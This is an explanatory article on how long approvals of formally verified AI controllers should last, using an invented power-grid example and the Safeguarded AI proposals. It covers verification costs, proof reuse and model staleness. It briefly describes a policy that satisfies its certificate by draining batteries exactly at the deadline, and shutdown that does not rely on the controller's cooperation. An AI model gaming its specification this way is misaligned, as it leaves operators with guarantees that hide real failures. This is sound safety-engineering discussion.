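# Choosing the renewal interval for verified AI controllers

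## What a verified AI controller is and why its approval expires

A controller is a program or device that reads measurements from a physical system and sends commands back to it, as a thermostat does with a boiler. In a verified AI controller, a trained AI policy, usually a neural network, produces the commands. The operator puts the controller into service with a proof, or at least a checked bound, that it will probably stay within stated safety limits for a stated period. The approval lapses at the end of that period, and the operator must then install a new controller with its own proof, obtain a new proof for the old one, or hand control to something more cautious. The renewal interval, T, is the time from a controller's entry into service to its scheduled expiry, and the practical problem is how long to make it.

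Much of the idea comes from David Dalrymple, a software engineer who directed a British research programme on it until 2026. Its logic comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines. Nobody appears to have published an account of a controller going through the whole cycle of approval, expiry and renewal, so any description of the cycle has to rely on proposals by Dalrymple and people who worked with him.

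### The parts of the system

A hypothetical controller that balances an electricity grid serves as the example here. All figures given for it are invented. Supply and demand on the grid must match from second to second. When they drift apart, the frequency of the current moves away from its nominal value, and if it moves far enough, protective equipment starts cutting customers off. The controller monitors the frequency, the demand and the output of wind and solar plants, and it controls when batteries charge and standby generators start.

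The choice of a grid is less arbitrary. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of the British programme, lists grid balancing among the candidates for an early demonstration. Dalrymple wanted problems that scientists already understand in principle, where small differences at the start do not make predictions unreliable and where existing methods give a baseline to beat. Grid balancing fits these criteria fairly well, and it is hard mostly because a grid has so many interacting parts.

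The operator first needs a **world model**, an explicit mathematical model of the controller's surroundings. For the grid, it would contain the lines and their capacities, the generators' response times, the daily pattern of demand and how solar output depends on cloud cover. Every conclusion of the proof depends on this model, which is why Dalrymple wants teams of people to audit it. His design combines ordinary probabilities with ranges to which nobody is willing to assign a probability (Knightian uncertainty). For example, cloud cover might follow a known distribution, while the number of unregistered rooftop panels is known only to lie between two limits. The safety bound then has to hold for the worst number in that range. Widening the ranges can keep the model valid for longer, but the controller must then guard against more possibilities and so performs worse on an ordinary day.

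A **safety specification** is a formal statement of what must not happen, usually with a maximum probability. For the grid, it could say that the probability of the frequency leaving a given band during the approval period is at most p. Dalrymple's own, subtler example limits the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. That baseline would be far too lenient for a grid, which may well fail if its controller does nothing, so the simpler limit on frequency is better.

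The **certificate** is the checkable evidence that the controller meets its specification in the world model. The idea comes from algorithms that output an answer along with enough extra information for a very simple second program to confirm it. An untrusted AI can then do the hard searching, because only the small checker has to be right. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, puts much of her hope in certificates that take far less work to check than to find (*Safeguarded AI*, the rewritten thesis of May 2026). Her standard example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity rather like energy that falls along every path the system can take, so that the system must settle down. Dalrymple also accepted weaker evidence, such as the record of a randomised calculation whose estimates approach the true probability as the computation grows, so a verified controller may come with a checked bound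 instead of a strict proof.

The last element is the **backup policy**, a more cautious controller with guarantees over a wider range of conditions. Dalrymple asked for one that takes over when verification of the high-performance policy fails, and accepted that it would perform less well. On a power grid, it might keep many more generators running than are likely to be needed, which is wasteful but makes the grid hard to destabilise. Ammann goes further and describes a main controller, a backup and a monitor that watches both in operation, with one certificate for the combined behaviour of all three.

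### Why the proof has an end date

The certificates that Dalrymple has in mind share a general form. They start from some condition A on the state of the system, x, at a time t₀, and limit the probability of some other condition B at a later time t₁:

if A holds of x(t₀), then P[B holds of x(t₁)] ≤ p

For the grid, A could be that the frequency is in its band and the batteries hold an adequate charge, and B that the frequency has left the band at some moment since t₀. The certificate guarantees nothing after t₁. A policy could keep the frequency almost perfect by draining the batteries, with the last of the charge running out exactly at t₁. Its certificate would be true, but the grid would be in trouble the next morning. Training that scores a policy only up to t₁ does nothing to discourage this.

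Logic alone does not always require an expiry date. To extend the guarantee past t₁, the engineers can count "the batteries are low at t₁" as a failure too. Condition A then holds again at the end of the period unless a failure has occurred, so the same proof applies to each later period. Over n periods, the total probability of failure is at most n times p. Some of the techniques that Dalrymple lists can work without a time horizon. For example, a barrier certificate, a function that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones, may cover unlimited time.

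Approval has to expire because the controller is verified inside a world model, which describes the grid as it was when the data was collected. Afterwards, households install solar panels and factories close. The growing mismatch between the model and the world is called staleness. Dalrymple lists keeping network models up to date with new rooftop solar as a possible application in its own right, which suggests he expected it to be a lot of work.

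An old objection is that no formal model can prove anything about the real world, because the map is not the territory. Dalrymple, writing as davidad in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), admitted that he had once made this objection himself. He had come to think that good enough models are plausible, though probably only if they include explicit ranges of the kind described above. Even if he is right, a model that was good enough when it was built becomes less accurate as the world changes, and an approval without an end date doesn't account for that.

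An expiring approval limits how long the operator may run a controller, whereas training an agent to stop is meant to change what the agent aims at. Dalrymple's scheme allows for both, and the training uses a reward that turns negative if the agent has not shut down by its deadline. The grid controller may be a fixed network that turns measurements into commands and has no goal of continuing to run, but its approval still expires. An agent that reliably shuts down on time may also have been unsafe while it was running. An operator who relies on expiry also needs a way to disconnect the controller without its cooperation.

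### One renewal from start to finish

Renewal covers everything from the decision to replace a certificate until the next controller is running. For the grid, the steps would be roughly as follows.

1. **Update the model.** Engineers collect recent measurements and a list of changes to the network, and AI tools propose patches to the world model. Dalrymple wanted version control for these patches, as programmers have for code. People review them, since an error here passes straight into the proof.
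2. **Derive a policy.** A training program lets a candidate controller practise in the updated model. The operator may also start from the existing controller and find that it needs little or no change.
3. **Verify it.** AI systems search for a certificate and the checker tests it. If the specification fails somewhere, the failing case goes back into training as an extra example, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.
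4. **Review it.** In the 2022 scheme the people with a stake in the outcome receive a report on the proposed policy and another on where things are heading without it, and then decide collectively. Kolly and Segerie, who explained the plan in April 2023 in a text that Dalrymple proofread, add red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the policy misbehave) and attempts to understand the network from the inside.
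5. **Deploy it.** The new controller takes over from the old one. This is the switchover, and on a live grid it happens while the demand keeps moving.
6. **Let it expire.** The certificate runs out on its date. By then the next controller should be ready, and if it is not, the backup policy has to take over.

The lead time, L, is the time from collecting the data in step 1 to entering service in step 5. When a controller enters service, its data are already L days old, and on the last day of its approval they are L + T days old. Halving T therefore halves the age of the data at expiry only if the engineers also halve L.

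The steps come from the published proposals, but the regular schedule is partly a reconstruction, because the proposals mostly describe a first deployment. Kolly and Segerie mention that operators can delete the high-level policy and repeat the earlier steps in case of a malfunction, and that a time limit makes it possible to restart everything if the result disappoints. Neither they nor Dalrymple works out what repeating the steps every few weeks for years would involve.

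### From the Open Agency Architecture to Safeguarded AI

The 2022 post had a much larger goal than controlling a power grid. davidad wanted an AI system that could end the "acute risk period", the years in which advanced AI might cause a catastrophe from which humanity does not recover, without creating a worse danger. His design, the Open Agency Architecture, separates three jobs: learning a model of the world and finding out what people want, planning against that model, and acting in real time. One of its four underlying hypotheses is that time limits can keep even very capable AI agents from locking the world into a particular course.

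He later marked the post as largely outdated and referred readers to his thesis for Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. The programme had a more modest first aim, to show in at least one narrow domain that a controller with quantitative guarantees could beat current practice. The thesis called for general methods to train policies with safety guarantees over a finite horizon, supported by a backup policy. By April 2025, nine teams were to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

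The plan has changed a good deal since. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained why he had stopped the competition for the machine-learning work shortly before applications closed. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities he meant to pay for would soon arrive anyway. The programme then dropped its planned second call for applications in cyber-physical systems (software-controlled physical processes, such as grids), though ARIA promises on its *Safeguarded AI* page that existing projects will run to their scheduled end.

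Ammann confirmed the new direction in May 2026. The £18 million once meant for machine learning went to modelling and verification tools, and cybersecurity became the first field of application. She still lists energy grids as a later application, once the tools have matured, but the programme ends in late 2027. The latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week sprints, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice gives 31 October 2026 as the next deadline for proposals.

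Better tools should make certificates cheaper, and Ammann wants a system in which new facts don't require rechecking everything already proved. But a trial that takes a controller on a real grid through several renewals now looks unlikely before the programme closes. Such a trial would show anyone choosing a renewal interval how long that controller's certificates stay valid.

### The intervals named so far

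The first interval on record comes from the 2022 post, in which davidad imagined that a founding coalition might set the time bound of the top-level policy, which makes the large decisions, at "some number of decades". A policy that runs for decades may entrench choices that people come to regret. But the policy is a stopgap until researchers solve a more ambitious form of alignment, so the time bound also depends on how long they need.

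In a later comment, Dalrymple gave a quite different figure for top-level agents, "~days", with human operators deliberating each time about whether to redeploy. Kolly and Segerie suggest a week for the high-level policy and a minute for the narrow agents it uses for small jobs, such as moving a robot arm.

The proposed periods range from a minute to decades, but they serve different purposes, so it would be odd to treat them as competing estimates of one quantity. The bound of decades limits lock-in. A bound of days or a week gives people a regular occasion to reconsider. The one-minute bound keeps a small task small, and in that case the top-level model decides on the next deployment without asking anyone. The specification gives another reason for short periods. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple was optimistic about writing down requirements that keep people safe for a few weeks,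 until something better turns up, and warn that relying on such a partial solution for decades could be risky. That warning is in tension with the figure in the first post, and neither text resolves it.

None of these numbers was calculated from costs. The trade-off behind the decades figure comes closest, but it leaves out the price of verification and the rate at which a model goes out of date. Kolly and Segerie give the week and the minute only as examples, introduced with "e.g.". The purposes of these intervals also don't fully apply to the grid. A program that charges batteries is unlikely to lock society into anything, and its operators can meet to reconsider it at any time. The main reason to renew it on a schedule is that its world model goes out of date, and the schedule should depend on how quickly that happens and on what a renewal costs.

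The renewal interval therefore has to balance three quantities. The first is the cost of producing each new certificate, which consists of computing time and the hours of the people who review the model and the policy. It favours long intervals. The second is staleness, which favours short intervals because an ageing model makes the controller perform worse and its safety bound harder to trust. The third is the loss when one controller hands over to the next, which ranges from a brief disturbance of the grid's frequency to, at worst, a violation of the specification caused by the renewal itself. This loss also favours long intervals, since renewing every day to keep the model fresh means 365 switchovers a year. Expressed in money, it is added to the costs of computing and review to give a single renewal cost, K, which the operator pays once per renewal.

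## Estimate what each re-verification costs

The operator has to pay for computing and human review before a new controller takes over. In the grid controller example, where all figures are invented, computing costs £20,000 per renewal and review costs £50,000. Renewing every 70 days therefore costs an average of £1,000 a day, and renewing every week costs £10,000 a day. Losses at the switchover add to these costs.

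Nobody appears to have published the cost of a real renewal. Research on formal verification gives decent evidence on computing costs, because tool developers test their tools on timed problems every year. There is much less evidence on the cost of review, and it comes mainly from the proposals for Safeguarded AI.

### What the money buys

Engineers spend the computing budget on refitting the world model to recent measurements, training or adapting a policy in the updated model, searching for a certificate, and running the checker on whatever the search returns. The review budget pays for people to examine what changed in the model and the safety specification and decide whether they still believe the assumptions.

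Some of these jobs repeat within a single renewal, and the operator pays for every failed attempt. If an attempt costs £8,000 and has a 40% chance of producing a certificate, the operator will need 2.5 attempts on average, costing £20,000. This assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which they probably don't. A policy that keeps failing in the same place may need a different design, so a few renewals will cost far more than the average.

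An operator can get a first estimate from a rehearsal, in which engineers update last year's model with the data collected since and go through the whole procedure without deploying the result. They should record machine time and working hours separately for each job, because better tools will shorten some jobs but not others.

### Why checking is cheaper than searching

A verifier has to show that no input makes a neural network misbehave, whereas one bad input is enough to show that the network can. Most of the networks in this research consist of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which neurons are on and which are off, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ such combinations, and the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

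Within one combination, a violation is possible only if a set of linear inequalities has a solution. Suppose that a violation would require both x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −2. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so there is no violation here. The certificate is the list of multipliers, in this case 1 and 1. Finding the multipliers for thousands of inequalities may take a solver a lot of computation, but the checker only has to multiply and add. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the checking time grows only linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the numbers. The checker uses exact fractions, so a rounding error in the solver can't make it accept an invalid certificate.

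A complete proof is a tree of such cases. The checker goes through the tree and does this arithmetic, which is much simpler than building the tree, as *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains. Checking takes little computation relative to the proof's length, but the tree can be huge. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A method that always found short proofs of safety would also settle whether NP equals coNP, a famous open problem in computer science, so nobody should count on one.

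Engineers can shorten proof checking by removing facts that the verifier learned but the final proof does not need. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) did this in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*. Their best method made proofs 37–82% smaller and checking 30–88% faster, but verification took 7–20% longer. An operator who checks each certificate once may not gain much from this. It makes more sense if a regulator and an insurer also want to run the checker themselves.

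In other kinds of verification, the check can take as long as the original work. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes checkers that AI agents built for the output of untrusted solvers. One test used 3,726 queries from Verus, a tool that proves properties of Rust programs. Producing and validating certificates for all of them took about as long as Verus took to verify the same code, so adding an independent check would roughly double the total time.

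Even after a training program has found a promising function for a barrier certificate, somebody still has to prove that it has the required properties at every state. If the function is itself a ReLU network, that proof is another hard problem. In the experiments in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025), listing the regions where the network is linear took most of the time. Ammann's hope for certificates that take far less work to check than to find is therefore only partly justified here, and the operator should budget for this proof as part of the search.

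### How much of the work each change requires

The cost of a renewal also depends on what has changed since the last one.

| What changed | Example on the grid | Work on the certificate | Work for reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the world model | Demand has grown by 3% | Try the old certificate on the new model, and search again if it fails | The new values and the data behind them |
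| Structure of the world model | A new type of battery adds variables | Search again, usually from scratch | New equations and ranges, and often the specification |
| Policy | Engineers have retrained the network | Prove the new policy safe, with help from the old proof if the architecture is the same | The policy's behaviour |

A change of parameters sometimes needs no new proof. Suppose the old model allowed for between 100,000 and 150,000 unregistered solar roofs, and the latest estimate is between 120,000 and 140,000. The old proof covered the worst case in the wider range, so it also covers the narrower one. If the latest estimate instead went up to 160,000, engineers would have to test the certificate again.

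For a verifier, changing the system model's parameters and retraining the policy can be almost the same task. In one set of benchmark problems, described below, the researchers merge the system model, the safety constraints and the policy into one large network. Refitting the model or retraining the policy changes only the weights of this network. A structural change alters its connections, which matters a great deal for reusing old proofs.

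### Reusing the last proof

Until recently, a verifier had to start over after even a slight change to a network. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes IVAN, a tool that starts from the proof for the network's previous version.

1. The verifier tries to prove the property for the old network with a rough estimate of the possible outputs. If the estimate is too rough, the verifier picks a neuron, splits the problem into the cases "on" and "off", and tries each case separately. IVAN records these splits as a tree.
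2. For the new network, IVAN goes straight to the final cases in the tree and skips the attempts that failed last time.
3. It also removes splits that did little to improve the estimate and puts the useful ones first.
4. If a case no longer goes through, the verifier splits it further as usual.

In a small example from Ugare and colleagues, verifying from scratch takes nine estimates. Reusing the old proof's tree reduces this to five, and pruning the tree as well reduces it to three. The method is safe because IVAN still proves every case for the new network and uses the old proof only as a guide to where to split.

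On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as a conventional verifier for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. The best case was 43 times as fast. The verification techniques in the comparison date from 2017 to 2021, so the gain over current tools may differ. The new network must have the same architecture as the old one because the tree refers to individual neurons. IVAN should therefore suit refitted parameters and retrained policies, at least if they fit into the kind of merged network described above, but it can't help much after a structural change.

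Faster proof search lowers the bill modestly. If half of the £20,000 goes on proof search, a speed-up of 2.4 times saves about £5,800, or 8% of the £70,000 for computing and review. Even a speed-up of 43 times saves only 14%.

More recent work gives reasons for caution about other forms of reuse. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied templates, which are ranges of values at an intermediate layer from which the verifier has already proved the property. If a later query produces values inside the template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. With slightly simpler notation than theirs, the speed-up is

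S = 1 / (1 + c − ρ(1 − k/n))

where n is the number of layers, k is the layer with the template, ρ is the share of queries that the template covers, and c is the cost of making and looking up templates as a share of ordinary verification time. Take a network with seven layers, a template after the second, and c = 0.1. If the template covers 80% of queries, verification is about 1.9 times as fast. If it covers 10%, verification is about 3% slower than without templates.

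Das and colleagues saw such slowdowns in practice. A template has to allow for every neuron that might be either on or off in any of the queries it covers. If these neurons differ a lot between queries, a template that covers many queries is too vague to prove anything. Their new tool first samples a few queries and drops the templates if the templates are unlikely to help. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method.

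*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) proposes a third kind of reuse, for a series of related questions about one unchanged network. The verifier stores the combinations of neuron states it has ruled out, and these remain ruled out when the next question is a narrower version of the last. This could help engineers who test a wide range of demand and then divide it into smaller ranges, but not those who have just replaced the controller.

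Given these results, an operator should budget for a full proof each time and treat any saving from reuse as a bonus.

### What verifiers can handle

Tool developers compete every year in VNN-COMP, the main competition for neural-network verification. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The tools ran on rented machines of similar price, and the time limits for all tasks in a benchmark could total at most six hours. The next round was scheduled for July 2026 (VNN-COMP, 2026), and its results should replace the figures below.

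Verification tools have become much faster on older problems. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that tell aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Verifying their properties originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 tasks with a limit of about two minutes per task.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Three tools solved every task on a group of image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters, but those tasks vary only five input numbers. Cersyve, the benchmark with the merged networks, is the closest to a controller renewal, and its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The verifier must check that a neural safety certificate is valid at every state of a control system with two to six state variables, including that a system starting in the safe set never leaves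 it. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved all twelve tasks, proving six certificates valid and refuting the other six. The runner-up solved ten.

These times don't include producing a certificate that someone else can check. The competition accepts a tool's result that a network is safe without requiring a proof, and Kaulen and colleagues list compulsory proofs as a long-term goal. Three of the seven tools gave wrong or unsupported answers in the main track, and most of those answers came from a tool that relies on sampling. Even a verifier that produces proofs may not be fully reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the proof checker built into one such verifier, Marabou, uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Other researchers have since used Imandra, a language suited to formal verification, to check Marabou's proofs.

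VNN-COMP mostly tests networks on their own. A second competition tests controllers together with the physical systems they control, by calculating every state the system could reach. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools handled 12 such systems. CORA, one of the tools, took 33 seconds to verify five seconds of flight by a small drone with 12 state variables. It could not verify that a spacecraft would keep to a speed limit for 40 seconds, because its estimate of the reachable states grew too large. It verified a controller that balances a pole on a cart only after the developers shrank the range of starting positions and speeds to 40% of its original size.

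The longest period in any of the 12 problems is 40 seconds, but the grid controller needs a certificate that covers weeks. These methods look hopeless for calculating reachable states that far ahead. A certificate like those in cersyve avoids the difficulty, because a system that can never leave the safe set is safe for as long as the model holds, but the examples so far are tiny. VNN-COMP includes a power-system benchmark with up to 402 inputs. In it, a network predicts how to run the generators, and the verifier checks for violations of physical limits. However, the benchmark covers single moments rather than behaviour over time, and fewer than half of the teams voted to include it in the main track.

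A realistic grid model would have far more than 12 state variables. The £20,000 figure therefore depends on tools improving a lot or engineers finding a much simpler model that is still accurate enough. For now, the operator should worry more about whether it can get a proof at all than about the price.

The way a controller is trained can greatly reduce the time needed to verify it. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained controller that steers a robot around an obstacle. It took 2.3 seconds to verify a second controller with the same architecture, which the developers had trained on sets of possible states rather than single points. This speed-up of about 180 times is much larger than the average gain from reusing proofs. It comes from a single example, but an operator who expects to renew a controller dozens of times has good reason to train it this way from the start.

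### Will AI make renewal nearly free?

AI tools may well greatly reduce the work of writing proofs. People have already written very large proofs, notably for seL4, the core of an operating system. Ammann points out that seL4 withstood determined attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew on board, but also that the effort of writing proofs has scaled poorly with system size, which she expects AI to change. The grid also poses a maintenance problem that an operating system does not, because it changes whether or not anyone is ready to update the proof, while programmers decide when to change their code.

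The AI-built checkers in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* are encouraging evidence that AI agents can do some work that used to require specialists in formal proof. One of them checks proofs in LRAT, a standard format for proofs from logic solvers. It is as fast as a leading unverified checker and about eight times as fast as an earlier verified one, though all timings come from one laptop that was also doing other work. The earlier verified checker offers a stronger guarantee, since its proof extends to the machine code, while the new one relies on the Rust compiler.

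The definition of a valid LRAT proof is short and undisputed, which makes it a precise target for verification. A correct model of the grid has no such definition. If the model leaves out a new type of inverter (the device that connects solar panels to the grid), an AI can still find a flawless proof and the checker will accept it, so somebody has to notice the omission.

Ammann accepts this, writing that as proof search grows, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. Part of her programme pays for tools that would show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team could supervise many AI agents. These tools might make review considerably cheaper, but she gives no measurements yet.

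There are two reasons to doubt that the cost of review will fall close to zero. Reviewers would rely on AI summaries of AI-proposed changes, and a flaw in a change could easily recur in its summary. Ammann herself says that the benefit depends on how reliable and well aligned the systems turn out to be. Engineers may also build more detailed models if proofs are cheap, which would give reviewers more to read.

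If computing became free and review costs stayed the same, each re-verification would still cost £50,000, down from £70,000. That would justify only somewhat more frequent renewals. Until an operator's own records show that review has become cheaper, it seems wise to assume that it hasn't.

### Review capacity and lead time

An operator with unlimited money might still be unable to renew every day. At £1,000 per person per day, £50,000 pays ten people for one five-day working week. If the same ten people carry out every review, they can finish only one a week, so the renewal interval can't be shorter than seven days, even if computing is free.

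A second team that starts halfway through the first team's review would allow a renewal every three and a half days. In general, if a review takes R days and n teams take turns, then

T ≥ R/n

Each review still takes R days, so the second team doesn't shorten the lead time, L. That team also needs a finished model to review, so the engineers have to prepare one renewal while the previous one is under review. If the operator finishes each renewal before collecting data for the next, T can't be shorter than L.

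The figure of £50,000 per renewal applies to reviewers who charge by the day and do other work in between. A permanent team costs the same whether it reviews ten models a year or forty, so an extra review costs almost nothing until the team is fully occupied. After that, the next review requires a new team. An operator with permanent staff should therefore compare the total costs of different staffing plans instead of counting £50,000 for each renewal. It should also leave the team some free time, since one difficult review would otherwise delay all the later ones.

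Lead time often depends on steps that cost little. A committee that meets once a month may need only an hour to approve a controller, but the wait for the meeting averages two weeks. Engineers may also need several weeks of measurements to tell a lasting change in demand from a spell of cold weather, and by then the earliest measurements are old. Failed proof attempts and waiting for a quiet period on the grid to make the switch add more delay. The controller therefore goes into service with an older model, which weakens its safety bound from the first day.

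Using more computers can shorten some of these delays. The cases in a proof tree are largely independent, so engineers can divide them among more machines and get the answer sooner at a similar total cost. Adding reviewers works less well, because someone has to understand how the changes fit together. Starting the review earlier is usually better. Reviewers can examine the changes to the world model while the new policy is training, and they can discuss the specification before that. If they find a mistake in the model after several days of training, the engineers must correct it and train the policy again. This will seldom happen with a routine change of parameters, so the early start is probably worth it. After a structural change, it may be cheaper to let the reviewers finish first.

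## Measure how fast the world model goes out of date

A renewal is worth paying for only if the controller would perform better with a new world model than with the old one. The staleness cost rate, a, is how much the controller's daily loss grows with each day of the model's age. In the grid example, a is £200 a day per day of age. When the data is 30 days old, the operator loses £6,000 a day through wasted fuel and badly timed battery charging, and at 70 days it loses £14,000 a day.

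A real operator would have to measure this rate. The evidence on how fast models go out of date comes from machine learning, most relevantly from forecasts of energy demand.

### Gradual, abrupt and recurring change

Rooftop solar changes a grid gradually, since each new installation takes only a little off the midday demand. Engineers might hope to keep up by multiplying the old solar forecast by the growth in total capacity. An error bound in *SolarBoost* (2025) shows when this can fail. If cᵢ is the old capacity in place i, c′ᵢ is the new capacity there, and r is the new total divided by the old total, then part of the bound is proportional to

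Σ |r·cᵢ − c′ᵢ|

Suppose two towns each have 100 MW of panels. If both grow to 150 MW, the sum is zero and the correction works. If one stays at 100 MW and the other reaches 200 MW, the total is the same but the sum is 100 MW, and the corrected forecast will be wrong whenever one town is sunny and the other cloudy.

The loss of a power line is an abrupt change. Power takes other routes within seconds, and a model that still includes the line is as wrong after an hour as after a month. Whether a change is abrupt can depend on the scale. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) notes that newly installed equipment often causes abrupt changes in the demand of single consumers and low-voltage lines. A single new heat pump can abruptly change a street's demand, even though ten thousand of them change a country's demand gradually.

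When changes recur, as seasonal demand does, the age of data can be a misleading guide to whether they are out of date. In *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (2026), the forecasters learned from whichever earlier 90-day period matched best. For the winter of 2024/25, this was the previous winter, although those data were about a year old. A world model that includes the season can follow such a cycle without a renewal.

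But data from past seasons also goes out of date. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts for a heating network in Munich. Replacing the older half of the last 12 weeks of data with six weeks from the same season a year earlier raised the forecast error from 11.7% to 12.7%, possibly because the network had expanded in the meantime.

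### Which changes undermine the proof

The frequency, the demand and the charge in the batteries are part of the grid's state. The controller measures them, and the certificate covers a range of their values. A cold evening with record demand is therefore no reason to renew the certificate if the demand is within that range.

The dynamics are the rules for how the state changes after each command. Suppose thousands of new solar panels have inverters that disconnect when the frequency drops. A small drop can now turn into a large one, even though the controller receives the same measurements and sends the same commands as before. The proof used the old rules, so it no longer applies.

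Machine-learning researchers make a similar distinction between covariate shift, in which a model's inputs change but the relation between input and output does not, and concept drift, in which the relation itself changes (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026, *Drift Happens*). Covariate shift can invalidate a certificate that limits a probability. If the world model assumes calm, cloudy weather on 5% of days and it now occurs on 15%, the true probability of a violation may exceed the certified limit, even though the grid responds to each kind of weather as before.

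Engineers can sometimes model a change in dynamics as a change in state. If the world model has a variable for each power line that shows whether it is working, the controller can read it and the proof can cover operation without that line. But this makes the proof larger. A grid with 30 lines has about a billion combinations of working and failed lines. Only 31 of them have at most one failure, so a proof that covers just those might be feasible, but it would no longer be valid if a second line failed.

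### How to draw an ageing curve

An ageing curve shows how a model's error grows with time since training. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues drew such curves for four standard types of model and 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. For each pair of model type and dataset, they simulated 20,000 deployments, each time training a model on the year of data before a random date and testing it after a random delay. They then plotted the model's error, divided by its error at training time, against its age.

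A grid operator could adapt this as follows.

1. **Rebuild past models.** Engineers go back to, say, 24 past dates. For each date they fit a world model using only the data available then, and derive a controller from it.
2. **Freeze the models and replay later data.** Each model predicts the weeks and months that followed, and the engineers record its errors.
3. **Measure the controller's loss.** A recording can't show how the grid would have responded to different commands. The engineers therefore run each old controller in a simulation based on the newest world model and work out its cost in pounds. This misses any change that the newest model also misses.
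4. **Subtract the loss of a fresh model.** A controller built on up-to-date data faces the same days, and the difference between the two is the loss from age.
5. **Plot the differences against age.** The plot should show the spread as well as the median.
6. **Fit a rate.** Over the ages that the operator might allow, engineers fit the line b + a·s, where s is the model's age in days. The slope is the staleness cost rate.

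Without step 4, a year that is easy to predict can hide the model's ageing. Spoek and colleagues trained eight forecasting models on data from 2020 and compared frozen copies with copies retrained whenever a statistical test detected a change. The errors below are percentages of mean demand, averaged over the eight models.

| Year | Error of the frozen models | Reduction from retraining, in percentage points |
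|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 19.96% | 0.88 |
| 2022 | 19.55% | 1.93 |
| 2023 | 22.85% | 3.19 |
| 2024 | 20.69% | 3.80 |

Ageing looks mild if judged by the frozen models alone, whose errors rise irregularly, with a linear trend of about 0.5 percentage points a year. The benefit of retraining rises every year, with a linear trend of about 1.0 percentage points a year. Even this may be an underestimate, because the retrained models were not always fresh. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison for clinical predictions, measuring each older model against a "newborn" one trained in the same year as the test.

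With 24 past models and dozens of test weeks, the plot has hundreds of points, but many share a model or a week. To get the uncertainty range in step 6, the engineers should therefore resample whole models. They draw 24 at random, with repeats allowed, fit the slope again, and do this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the slopes gives a rough range, which will often be wide because there are few models. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, expect an organisation to have at most 10 to 20 past models. They recommend simple methods such as linear regression for so little data, and they predict a distribution of future losses instead of a single number.

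Error also doesn't always grow in a straight line as a model ages. One of Vela and colleagues' neural networks stayed accurate for about a year and then failed quickly, while a linear model trained on the same data remained accurate. An operator who has tested models only up to 100 days old shouldn't extend a straight line to 200 days.

### How quickly models have aged in practice

Vela and colleagues found that quality declined with age in 91% of their 128 combinations of model and dataset. All of the models were reasonably accurate at the start, so poor initial training doesn't explain the decline. But the researchers deliberately left out datasets with abrupt changes, and the 91% is the share of combinations that declined, not the rate of decline. The result is a good reason to measure ageing, but it doesn't help in choosing a value for a.

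Hertel and colleagues compared an electricity forecasting model retrained every month with one retrained every year. Monthly retraining gave smaller errors both for a German transmission area and for 200 low-voltage feeders (the lines that supply local streets). Some of the gain on the feeders may have come from having more data, since the feeder records cover only two years and each retraining used all the data available by then. That would still be a benefit of renewal, but it would shrink as the records grew.

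Retail forecasts provide a counterexample. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that, for all but one of the models, the error hardly depended on how often they were retrained. On one of the datasets, less frequent retraining was significantly better. An operator might likewise find that a is close to zero, in which case frequent renewals would waste money.

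Forecasts within the same system can also lose accuracy in different ways. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control of Charging Energy Hubs with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a controller whose solar forecasts rose and fell in accuracy with the seasons, while its electricity price forecasts got worse as 2021 went on. To improve the price forecasts, the paper suggests adding an input such as the daily gas price, which refitting the old model every week would not have supplied.

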